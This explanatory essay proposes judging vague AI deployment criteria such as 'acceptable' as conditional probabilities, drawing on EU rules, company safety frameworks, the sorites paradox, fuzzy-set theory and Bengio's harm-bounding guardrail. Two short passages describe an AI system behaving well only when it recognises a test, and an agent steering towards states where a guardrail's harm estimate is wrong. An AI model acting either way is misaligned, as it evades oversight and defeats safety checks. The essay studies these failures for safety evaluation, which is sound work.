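# Judging vague AI safety criteria, such as "acceptable" deployment readiness, as conditional probabilities

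## Why "acceptable" is a vague criterion in deployment decisions

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and the tests usually turn up some failures. A chat assistant may refuse most requests for help with a crime but still answer a few. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a regulator may later ask how that person decided. Company policies, legal codes and safety arguments all rely on "acceptable" or related words such as "sufficient" and "severe", none of which has a sharp boundary.

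An evaluator can handle a vague word like "acceptable" by answering in degrees. The evaluator takes a precise fact about the system, such as the share of hostile test prompts that draw a harmful answer, and states how probable it is that "acceptable" applies given that fact. This probability is usually written P(A | x), where A stands for "the risk of this deployment is acceptable" and x for the precise fact. The approach is a proposal that draws on the philosophy of vagueness, research on expert judgement, the engineering of safety cases and the statistics of testing, and it has not become standard practice among developers.

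### The word in codes, company frameworks and safety cases

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, roughly risks of large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), under which they may proceed with development, sale or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are "acceptable". Under Commitment 4 of the safety chapter, signatories set their own criteria for accepting these risks. For most risks, they must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then apply the criteria with a safety margin, which allows for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. They must also give a detailed justification to the AI Office, the European Commission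 body that supervises these models.

The tiers are measurable, but the Code leaves it to the provider to describe and defend how it gets from a tier to a judgment of "acceptable". The risk estimates behind that judgment need not be numerical. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical".

The text of the Code of Practice has not changed since July 2025. The European Commission still publishes that version on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and in its *General FAQ* it promises a review at least every two years. A Commission report of October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, keeps the original numbering. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting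 AI models under the microscope* (2026). Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers partly write the definitions that the Office enforces.

Industry documents have a similar structure. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two kinds of threshold in members' policies. "Enabling capability thresholds" mark abilities, such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology, that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses one, the company uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether the model is safe enough with the safeguards in place. The companies' criteria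 for this judgment rely on adverbs. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" harm.

Safety cases use the same vocabulary in their top-level claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for hacking ability. Its main claim is that the model "poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed". The template breaks this claim down into ones that a test can support directly, such as that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of exercises. Goemans and colleagues note that upper claims in such arguments tend to be vague and lower ones specific.

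Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments in companies' frameworks make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. They scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

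The scores on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, are a better guide to vagueness than the median, which also reflects points lost for having no risk officer or no internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, often because its framework used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI did put figures on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The study covers only documents, so a company may be more exact in private. The study's scoring is also somewhat vague, since the researchers concede that the line between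 "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, is not always sharp.

Companies have since revised some of these frameworks. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic issued a substantially different version 3.0 in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Revisions do not always make a framework more precise. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues document that the next version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates".

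The companies' vague wordings also differ from one another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three developers. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do against "reasonably hardened targets", whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could meet the first threshold but not the second. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

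### Telling vagueness from other kinds of doubt

Philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*. Here, a borderline case is one in which competent assessors who know all the relevant facts may still be unsure or disagree about whether the term applies. For example, a public chat assistant's harmful-answer rate is the share of hostile test prompts to which it gives a harmful answer. Most assessors would call the risk acceptable at a rate of 0.001% with only mild harms, but not at 60%. At 0.5%, say, a careful assessor could read every transcript and still be unsure whether the risk is acceptable.

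Hesitation can also come from ambiguity, which calls for a different remedy. Suppose a developer announces that a model's cyber risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that measure risk against a fixed historical baseline, such as the world of 2023, and companies that count only the marginal risk a model adds to what is already available. A model might be acceptable in the marginal sense and unacceptable in the historical one. The developer can resolve the ambiguity by stating which sense it meant, and regulators can narrow the choice. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they may invoke marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, as Digital Magazin reported in *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Even when the sense is clear, there are still borderline cases. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man"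 is less ambiguous than "tall", but some men of that period are neither clearly tall nor clearly not.

Ignorance of the facts is also different from vagueness. A developer that has tried only 200 prompts on its assistant may doubt whether the risk is acceptable because it does not know how often the assistant fails. Another 20,000 prompts might settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a relative borderline case, meaning that it is unclear only relative to a given means of finding out. Its example is a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle.

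The distinction matters because a developer could misuse it by calling a question borderline, which suggests that further testing is pointless. People have been wrong about that before. The Encyclopedia mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable until someone traces the body down from the rib cage. An evaluator should therefore be slow to attribute doubt to the vagueness of "acceptable" while easy tests remain undone.

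Assessors can also disagree about values. Two assessors may agree that the assistant's rate is 0.5% and use the same baseline. One thinks that free medical advice for people without a doctor outweighs the occasional dangerous answer, while her colleague gives such benefits little weight when strangers bear the harm. Both may be sure of their verdicts, and a precise definition of "acceptable" would not resolve their dispute, because they would disagree about where to set the threshold. Vagueness is a different problem, since it can leave even a single assessor with settled values unsure of the verdict. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question that someone outside the safety case must answer, taking benefits into account. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves it to public discussion and democratic decision-making.

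A panel's doubts usually come from all of these sources at once. To isolate the doubt that comes from the word "acceptable" itself, an evaluator has to state the baseline, give the panel the facts and specify whose benefits and harms count before asking for a judgement.

### The sorites argument with a harmful-answer rate

Vagueness would be a minor nuisance if people could simply agree to treat nearly identical cases alike. An ancient puzzle, the sorites (from the Greek for "heap"), shows why they cannot. Applied to the chat assistant, it runs as follows:

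1. A harmful-answer rate of 0.01% is acceptable.
2. If any given rate is acceptable, then a rate 0.01 percentage points higher is acceptable too.
3. Therefore a rate of 50% is acceptable.

The first premise seems safe to assume. The second seems reasonable because a sensible reviewer wouldn't reverse a decision over one more harmful answer in 10,000 prompts. But applying it 4,999 times leads from 0.01% to 50%, and it is absurd to conclude that a 50% rate is acceptable.

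The obvious reply is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic this implies that some particular rate is acceptable while the rate one step above it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this for the parallel case of when a child stops being a child. The word "acceptable" would have an exact boundary, perhaps at 0.73% or 1.18%, though nobody could locate it. Some philosophers accept this. Others revise the logic, for instance by allowing degrees of truth, or hold that the boundary shifts with the context.

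Developers can also face this argument in practice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal assessments can allow "risk creep", in which several models each add a small increase in risk that crosses no threshold, and the increases compound. A reviewer who compares each release only with the previous one in effect relies on premise two.

Adding a middle category does not solve the problem. If a company sorts rates into green, amber and red, with amber for borderline cases, it is unclear where green ends and amber begins, just as it is unclear at what minute twilight starts. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some regard it as an illusion, and the Encyclopedia cites evidence that a minority of fluent speakers do draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Even so, the company now has to defend two boundaries instead of one.

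Learning that a case is borderline is informative. The Encyclopedia's example is a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Its owner does not know that it is seaworthy and ought to lower his confidence accordingly. Likewise, a developer who concedes that a risk is borderline acceptable is no longer entitled to assert flatly that it is acceptable. Probabilities suit such cases because they can fall gradually. Confidence that "acceptable" applies could drop from nearly 1 at a rate of 0.01% to nearly 0 at 50%, falling by an average of about 0.0002 at each of the 4,999 steps of 0.01 percentage points.

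### Conditional probability and odds

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another holds. Its definition is

P(A | x) = P(A and x) / P(x)

for any x whose probability is above zero. An invented example makes this concrete. A company has records of 200 past deployment reviews. Its panel judged the risk acceptable in 90 of them and unacceptable in 110. In 50 of the 200 reviews the system had a harmful-answer rate of 0.5%, and in 40 of those 50 the panel judged the risk acceptable. For a review picked at random, P(A and x) is 40/200, or 0.20, and P(x) is 50/200, or 0.25. Dividing gives P(A | x) = 0.8. Without the condition the probability is only 90/200, or 0.45.

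P(x | A) is the share of acceptable cases that had a rate of 0.5%, which is 40/90, or about 0.44. People often confuse it with P(A | x), the share of cases with a rate of 0.5% that were acceptable.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, here 4/5, or 0.8. Odds are convenient because they can be updated on new information by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the information if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the company's records, a rate of 0.5% appeared in 40 of the 90 acceptable cases and in 10 of the 110 unacceptable ones, so the likelihood ratio is (40/90)/(10/110), about 4.9. The odds before anyone looked at the rate were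 90 to 110, about 0.82. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 1, the same answer as before.

Here the probability comes from counting past verdicts, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A new kind of system may have no such records, in which case an assessor has to estimate P(A | x) by judgement.

In P(A | x), the condition x has to be a precisely defined fact about the system. "The model is fairly robust" doesn't qualify, because "fairly robust" is also vague. "The model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of prompts drawn from this set, under this grading rule, with its filters switched on" is much better. The condition also differs from the evidence for it. Ten harmful answers in 2,000 trials give an estimated rate of 0.5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%. An assessor who states P(A | x) supposes that the rate is 0.5% and treats uncertainty about the measurement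 separately.

### A sharp cut-off or an overall verdict

Organisations that want to avoid probabilities have two simpler options. The first is to replace the vague word with a number, for example by calling a deployment acceptable if and only if the harmful-answer rate is below 1%. Outsiders can check such a threshold, and a company cannot quietly reinterpret it after a disappointing test. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds across companies so that no developer gains by adopting a weaker or less checkable one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

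A cut-off replaces the original question with a different one. Stipulating that "child" means anyone under eighteen changes the subject, as the Stanford Encyclopedia argues for such cases, without showing where childhood ends. People can judge the stipulation only by how simple and useful it is and how well it preserves the clear cases. A cut-off at 1% also separates systems at 0.99% and 1.01%, which hardly differ, while grouping 1.01% with 40%. The number also needs a basis. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their safety case because, in their view, nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably, and a number would have suggested more rigour than the methods could deliver. The later attempt by Anterola and colleagues partly supports this view. It produced a workable threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the cyber calculation rests on illustrative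 values that they chose themselves, and they found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support any figure.

The other option is to keep the word and let experienced people weigh everything together. Company frameworks mostly end this way. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination", and at OpenAI the leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk. People making an overall judgment can consider things that no single rate captures, such as who will use the system or how quickly the company could withdraw it. But readers can't tell from a bare "acceptable" which facts decided the outcome or whether a rate twice as high would have changed it. A deployment that barely passed also gets the same label as one that passed easily. Two reviewers who both answer "acceptable"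 may therefore still disagree about how large the risk is and why it is acceptable.

Safety cases also have this last defect when their claims are all-or-nothing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their own template treats a claim with enough support as true, although developers' confidence in such claims would in reality vary. They suggest assigning a probability to each claim and carrying those probabilities up through the argument.

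## Writing a vague criterion as a conditional probability

### From Borel's heap to P(A | x)

The idea of answering a vague question with a probability goes back at least to 1907, when the French mathematician Émile Borel published an essay on the sorites paradox. *Borel on the Heap*, a historical and critical study, describes the essay as likely the first statistical account of vagueness. Borel thought "Is this a heap?" was a badly framed question if people could answer only yes or no. People disagree about whether a given pile of wheat is a heap, and the share who call it one can rise gradually as the pile grows. A smooth curve from 0 to 1 then replaces a sharp cutoff at which 325,647 grains never make a heap and 325,648 always do. Borel based the curve on the Gaussian law, the bell-shaped pattern that measurement errors often follow.

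He later explicitly compared this to measurement. If several careful experimenters measure the same quantity, 30% might find that its last decimal is 5, 50% that it is 6 and 20% that it is 7. For a second quantity very close to the first, the percentages will be similar but usually not identical. In the same way, adding one grain slightly changes the share of people who say "heap", although nobody could point to the grain that made the difference. This undercuts the second premise of the sorites argument, which relies on small steps making no difference at all.

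Borel also had economics in mind. Suppose a shop has reason to cut a price by half a cent every week but changes its prices only in steps of five cents. The shopkeeper could decide each week that half a cent is too little to act on, and never cut the price. If the shopkeeper instead has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the price by five cents each week, the expected fall over 52 weeks is 26 cents, the same as 52 half-cent cuts.

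Borel's probabilities in 1907 were frequencies, meaning shares of actual answers. He also denied that there was a true boundary to discover.

The idea came up again in the debate over fuzzy sets, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. An object can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, and the set's membership function gives each object's degree. In *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, Zadeh (2011) recalls that Loginov suggested reading this function as a conditional probability in 1966.

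The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman used this suggestion to attack fuzzy sets. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), he argued that fuzzy sets have exactly the same representation as the corresponding probabilistic approach. His opponents Dubois and Prade report his position, using the word "young" as an example, in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013, first presented in 1988). On his view, the degree to which a person of age x is young is P(young | x). He treats vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over the possible meanings can represent.

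Cheeseman took a probability to measure someone's belief in a proposition given particular evidence, so he did not need repeated trials. That suits deployment decisions, many of which have no close precedent. But he was inconsistent about the direction of the conditional. *In Defense of Probability* (1985) describes an object's degree of membership in a set A as how likely its observed features x would be if it belonged to A, which is P(x | A) rather than P(A | x). An evaluator therefore has to state which one they mean.

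Hisdal gave the probability a more concrete meaning. As Dubois and Prade describe her view, a word like "young" has a clear-cut meaning for each individual and becomes fuzzy only across a group. P(young | x) is then the proportion of people who say that x agrees with their notion of young. In *Are grades of membership probabilities?* (1988), Hisdal instead defines the degree as one person's estimate of the probability that people would apply the label to an object whose exact value is x. Under the first definition, an evaluator can poll twenty assessors and count how many apply the label. Under the second, the evaluator can ask one assessor to predict how people in general would answer, which takes less effort, but the assessor can be wrong about how the people concerned would answer.

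In *Conditional Probability, fuzzy sets, and possibility*, Coletti and Scozzafava (2004) give the most careful formulation, interpreting a fuzzy set as an event together with its conditional probabilities. Coletti and Vantaggi (2013) restate the proposal in full in *Conditional non–additive measures and fuzzy sets*. The event is "You claim that the person is young", rather than "the person is young", where "You" is a real or imagined assessor. The assessor either makes the claim or doesn't, so the event has no borderline cases of the usual kind. The degree of membership at x is the probability that the assessor makes the claim, given that the person's age is x.

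When the event is an assessor's claim, an evaluator has to word the answers so that calling a risk unacceptable is distinct from not calling it acceptable. Suppose that 12 of 20 assessors call a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% acceptable, 5 call it unacceptable and 3 say neither. The probability that an assessor calls the rate acceptable is 0.60, and the probability that an assessor does not is 0.40, but the probability that an assessor calls it unacceptable is only 0.25. An evaluator who reports 0.60 and lets readers infer that 40% called the rate unacceptable has misdescribed the panel.

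Coletti and Vantaggi also treat conditional probability as something an assessor can state directly, following Bruno de Finetti. The ratio P(A and x) / P(x) is undefined when P(x) is zero, and on a continuous scale any exact rate, such as 0.5000%, may well have probability zero. With de Finetti's approach, an assessor can still say how probable the claim would be at that rate. The stated probabilities only have to be coherent, meaning that some full set of conditional probabilities could contain them all.

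### A cut-off for each assessor

None of this explains why P(A | x) has the value it has. The threshold model does, by assuming that each assessor draws a sharp line and that the lines differ. For a harmful-answer rate, which should be low, it works as follows:

1. Each assessor has a cut-off T, the highest rate that he or she would still call acceptable.
2. An assessor who learns that the rate is x accepts it if x is no higher than T.
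3. The cut-offs vary, so T has a probability distribution across the panel.
4. For an assessor drawn at random, the probability of acceptance is the probability that T is at least x. In symbols, P(A | x) = P(T ≥ x).

For a quantity that should be high, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks, T is the lowest acceptable value and the inequality reverses, so P(A | x) = P(T ≤ x).

In an invented example, 20 assessors receive the same description of a chat assistant, its users and the harms at stake. Eighteen would accept a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, 12 would accept 0.5%, 6 would accept 1% and one would accept 2%. Dividing each count by 20 gives values for P(A | x) of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05.

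The differences between these values show where the cut-offs lie. Two assessors have a cut-off below 0.1%, six at least 0.1% but below 0.5%, six between 0.5% and 1%, five between 1% and 2%, and one at 2% or more. The curve drops fastest where many cut-offs lie close together. If all 20 assessors had the same cut-off, the curve would be a step, as it is under an official limit.

An evaluator can use Borel's Gaussian law to estimate P(A | x) at rates the panel was not asked about. If the cut-offs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.7% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, P(A | x) is about 0.88, 0.66, 0.27 and 0.005 at the four rates. The first three are close to the panel's answers. The last is a tenth of the panel's 0.05, and a panel of 20 is too small to show which is nearer the truth. The bell curve also puts about 8% of cut-offs below zero, which would mean that some assessors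 reject even a system that never fails. The curve is a convenient approximation, but an evaluator should not rely on it at the extremes.

The model also covers criteria that depend on more than one number. Goodman (1980) showed that any randomly chosen set produces a membership function, whose value at x is the probability that the set contains x. Dubois and Prade use the same construction for "young", where each possible meaning of the word is a range of ages. For "acceptable", the set would contain every combination of facts that a given assessor would accept. One assessor might tolerate frequent mild harms but no severe ones, while her colleague tolerates a rare severe harm but not frequent mild ones. Neither set contains the other, so a single cut-off cannot describe both assessors. An evaluator can still count how many assessors' sets contain a given combination.

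Dubois and Prade allow the distribution of T to be either the share of individuals who hold each meaning or one person's subjective probability for each meaning, so an assessor who is unsure of her own cut-off can also have a smooth curve. *Modeling vagueness*, a set of course notes on statistical models of language, presents a model with separate terms for how fuzzy each comparison with the threshold is, how much thresholds differ between participants, how context moves a threshold, and how much noise there is in the answers participants give on a slider from 0 to 1. A single figure of 0.60 doesn't show which of these sources produced it. It could come from 12 confident assessors who say yes and 8 equally confident ones who say no, or from 20 assessors who are each 60% sure.

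The wording of the question can also move the cut-offs. In *Vague judgment*, Égré (2017) develops Borel's idea into a model in which a person registers a magnitude with some noise, then compares it with a subjective criterion. He represents "x is clearly tall" as the judgement "x is tall" with a shifted criterion. An assessor who reads a rate as a printed number has little perceptual noise, so the judgement depends mostly on the criterion. A panel asked whether a rate is "clearly acceptable" will presumably apply lower cut-offs than one asked whether it is "acceptable", so its whole curve will be lower.

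### Why the values need not add up to 1

The panel's four probabilities add up to 1.85. They don't have to add up to 1, because each is conditional on a different rate. Only the probabilities of accepting and not accepting the same rate must add up to 1. If the rate is 0.5%, for example, a randomly drawn assessor accepts it with probability 0.60 and does not accept it with probability 0.40. If the panel also considered a rate of 0.05%, the total across rates would rise by perhaps another 0.95, and the panel's judgments would still be consistent.

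Statisticians call such a curve a likelihood. It gives the probability of one fixed event, here the claim "acceptable", under different hypotheses about x. It is not a distribution over x and doesn't show which rate the system actually has. Coletti and Vantaggi prove that any values between 0 and 1 are coherent across a finite list of such hypotheses, so long as the event is neither impossible nor certain under any of them. The threshold model also requires that the probability of acceptance never rise as the harmful-answer rate rises.

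*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) uses this freedom to distinguish degrees of membership from probabilities. One can ask how a decision would change if a single degree of membership changed and nothing else did. One can't ask this about a single probability in a distribution, because raising it means lowering at least one other. In the example, the panel could reconsider the 0.5% rate and lower its answer from 0.60 to 0.50 without changing the other three, but a tester who becomes more confident that the rate is 0.1% must become less confident in some other rate. This difference does not rule out a probabilistic reading of the curve, because conditional probabilities under different conditions can also change independently.

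### From test results to P(A | E)

An evaluator rarely knows x. Tests provide evidence, E, which usually leaves several rates possible. The law of total probability combines the panel's judgement with this uncertainty:

P(A | E) = Σ P(A | x) × P(x | E)

The sum covers all possible rates. Each term is the probability that an assessor would accept a particular rate, multiplied by the probability of that rate given the test results.

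Suppose that, after tests of the same invented assistant, the probability is 0.5 that its rate is 0.1%, 0.3 that it is 0.5%, 0.2 that it is 1%, and 0 that it is 2%. The example uses only four possible rates to keep the sum short.

| Rate x | Assessors who accept, of 20 | P(A given x) | P(x given E) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 18 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
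| 1% | 6 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.69 |

P(A | E) is therefore 0.69, the probability that a randomly drawn panel member would call the risk acceptable on learning the true rate. If the evaluator had used only the most probable rate, they would have reported 0.90 and hidden the one-in-five chance that the rate is 1%, which most of the panel rejects. More testing can show which rate is correct. If it is 0.5%, the probability becomes 0.60, and measuring the rate further will not resolve the panel's remaining disagreement.

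The bell-curve version of P(A | x) also gives 0.69. The two curves differ by a factor of ten at 2%, but this barely affects the result because the tests have all but ruled out that rate. An evaluator can use such comparisons to decide which rates deserve the panel's time.

The panel and the testers can also work separately. Coletti and Vantaggi report that any curve of this kind is coherent with any probability distribution over x, so the two sets of numbers cannot contradict each other. The panel can therefore settle P(A | x) without seeing the test results, and the testers can settle P(x | E) without knowing where the panel drew its lines. This separation also makes it harder for a developer to relax its idea of "acceptable" after a disappointing test.

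People who reject the probabilistic reading of the curve can still accept the sum and its result of 0.69. Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event as the average of its membership function, weighted by the probability of each value, and Dubois and Prade point out that Cheeseman's formula is the same. They object to how the result is interpreted, because they don't consider "young" an event in the ordinary sense.

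Because the curve is a likelihood, an evaluator can also use it to infer the rate from an assessor's verdict. Suppose a reader knows the test results, and a randomly drawn assessor who has learned the true rate says only "acceptable". The reader's new probability for each rate is its product in the table divided by 0.69. The probability of a 0.1% rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.65, while the probability of a 0.5% rate falls from 0.3 to 0.26 and that of a 1% rate falls from 0.2 to 0.09. The reader has learned something about the rate from the vague word, though much less than if the assessor had stated it.

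### When x leaves out something that matters

The formula depends on the assumption that the evidence bears on A only through x. Without that assumption, the first factor in the sum would have to be P(A | x, E), the probability of acceptance given both the rate and everything else the tests showed. Using P(A | x) instead is safe only if an assessor who already knows the rate would learn nothing else relevant from the evidence.

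A harmful-answer rate can easily fail this condition because it doesn't measure how bad the answers were. Suppose the panel assumed that a typical harmful answer was a crude insult or careless medical advice, then read the transcripts and found that nearly all the harmful answers were usable instructions for making a poison. The estimated rate is unchanged, but now only 10 of the 20 assessors would accept a rate of 0.1%, 4 would accept 0.5% and one would accept 1%. The sum becomes 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.32, less than half the original figure.

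The gap between the test and actual use can cause the same failure. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, warns that an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If x is the rate on a fixed set of test prompts, signs that the system recognised the test don't change x, but they should make an assessor less willing to accept the system. An assessor who applies the formula mechanically would ignore those signs.

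The evaluator can fix this by adding the missing fact to the condition. Here x could become a pair, the rate and the severity of the worst typical answer, or the rate in actual use could replace the rate on the test. Each addition gives the panel more to judge. Four rates and three levels of severity make 12 cases for every assessor, and the testers must estimate the probability of each combination. No list of conditions will include everything, so the evaluator should at least let the assessors see the evidence afterwards and say whether anything in it would change their answers.

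### The probability of harm in Bengio's guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two steps to AI agents, which take actions rather than only answering questions. It studies a guardrail that checks each proposed action while the system is running and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The check applies to individual actions rather than a whole deployment, and the vague word is "harm" rather than "acceptable". The paper takes the tolerable level of risk as given, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

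In their simplest example, an agent in state s considers an action a, which will lead to some new state s′. A theory, written τ, is a possible account of how the world works, and it gives a probability for each new state. Leaving out a term for the agent's reward, the probability of harm under that theory is

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(harm | s′)

The new state s′ plays the role of the harmful-answer rate x. P(s′ | s, a, τ) expresses uncertainty about the facts, like P(x | E), and P(harm | s′) expresses how far the vague word applies once the facts are fixed, like P(A | x). The example also assumes that harm depends only on the new state. Bengio and colleagues note that a language model that encodes human preferences could specify P(harm | s′), though perhaps unreliably.

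They describe how an agent could exploit this part of the formula. If P(harm | s′) is correct in ordinary states but wrong in a few that are hard to reach, the agent can steer towards those states, and the guardrail will record no harm even though harm has occurred. The agent can thus target an omission that would only bias an evaluator's estimate.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder to free disk space. There is a 90% chance that the folder holds only temporary files, an 8% chance that it holds drafts somebody would miss, and a 2% chance that it holds the only copy of important records. The probability that "harm" applies is 0 for losing the temporary files, 1 for losing the records, and 0.3 for losing the drafts, which is a less clear case. The probability that deleting the folder causes harm is therefore 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.044.

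Bengio and colleagues instead assume that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that uncertainty about how to interpret the specification is part of the posterior over theories, meaning the probability of each theory given the data. In the folder case, under one theory only the loss of the records is harm, and the probability of harm is 0.02. Under another, the loss of the drafts is also harm, and the probability is 0.10. If the theories have posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044, the same as before.

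Both choices give the same average, but the choice matters because the guardrail need not use it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The correct member may be outvoted if the committee averages its predictions, but the committee will not underestimate the risk if it relies on the member who predicts the most harm. The guardrail therefore searches for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. In the folder case, that is the broader reading of "harm", which gives a probability of harm of 0.10. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.05 would allow the deletion if it used the average but block it if it used the broader reading. If the ambiguity had stayed inside P(harm | s′), every theory would have given 0.044, so the guardrail would have had no more cautious theory to use.

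Bengio and colleagues prove two main versions of the bound. Both require a countable collection of theories in which the true theory has a prior probability above zero. One version applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability this theory predicts, but the theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

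The other version allows the data to change over time, as they do when an agent learns from its own actions. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows that prior probability for certain. If it were 0.01 and the developer wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.0005, so the guardrail would have to consider very improbable theories.

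*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned critique, focuses on the requirement that the true theory be in the collection. It argues that checking this for an open-ended system amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish, and that the bound offers nothing if the requirement fails. Bengio and colleagues describe a partial fallback for independent data, in which the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. This does not restore the bound, because the closest available theory may still underestimate harm.

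Data may also fail to settle what "harm" means, because they can favour one theory over another only if the two predict different observations. In the folder case, the narrow and broad readings are the same on what the files are and what deletion does to them. Evidence therefore cannot change the odds between the readings unless it includes people's verdicts on lost drafts. The version for independent data excludes such pairs, because it assumes that all the theories predict different distributions of observations. The version for changing data drops that assumption and can keep both readings. However, it still assumes that one reading is true, whereas Borel would have denied that a borderline case has a true answer.

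Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a set limit. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrails rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, they rarely intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like simple averaging over the theories. Harm in this game meant exceeding an exact number, so the experiment did not test how the method handles a vague word. Bengio and colleagues list vague wording as an open problem and suggest that a system could learn to turn sentences into formal statements and keep a probability for each interpretation.

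## What the number measures, and the case against calling it a probability

The figure of 0.60 for a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% is the share of the panel's assessors, 12 of 20, who said "acceptable". Philosophers who attach numbers to vague statements have usually meant something else. Some deny that the numbers are probabilities at all, and their main evidence is how people use the word "and".

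### Five readings of 0.6

On Borel's reading, which is the simplest, 0.6 is correct if 60% of the relevant people would call the rate acceptable. An evaluator can check this by deciding whether the relevant people are engineers, regulators or the public, and then asking them. None of them has to feel any doubt. In *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, Wright imagines a man who holds every opinion with complete conviction but otherwise applies vague words much as other people do. If a panel of such people had different cut-offs, the share calling a rate acceptable would still change smoothly as the rate changed.

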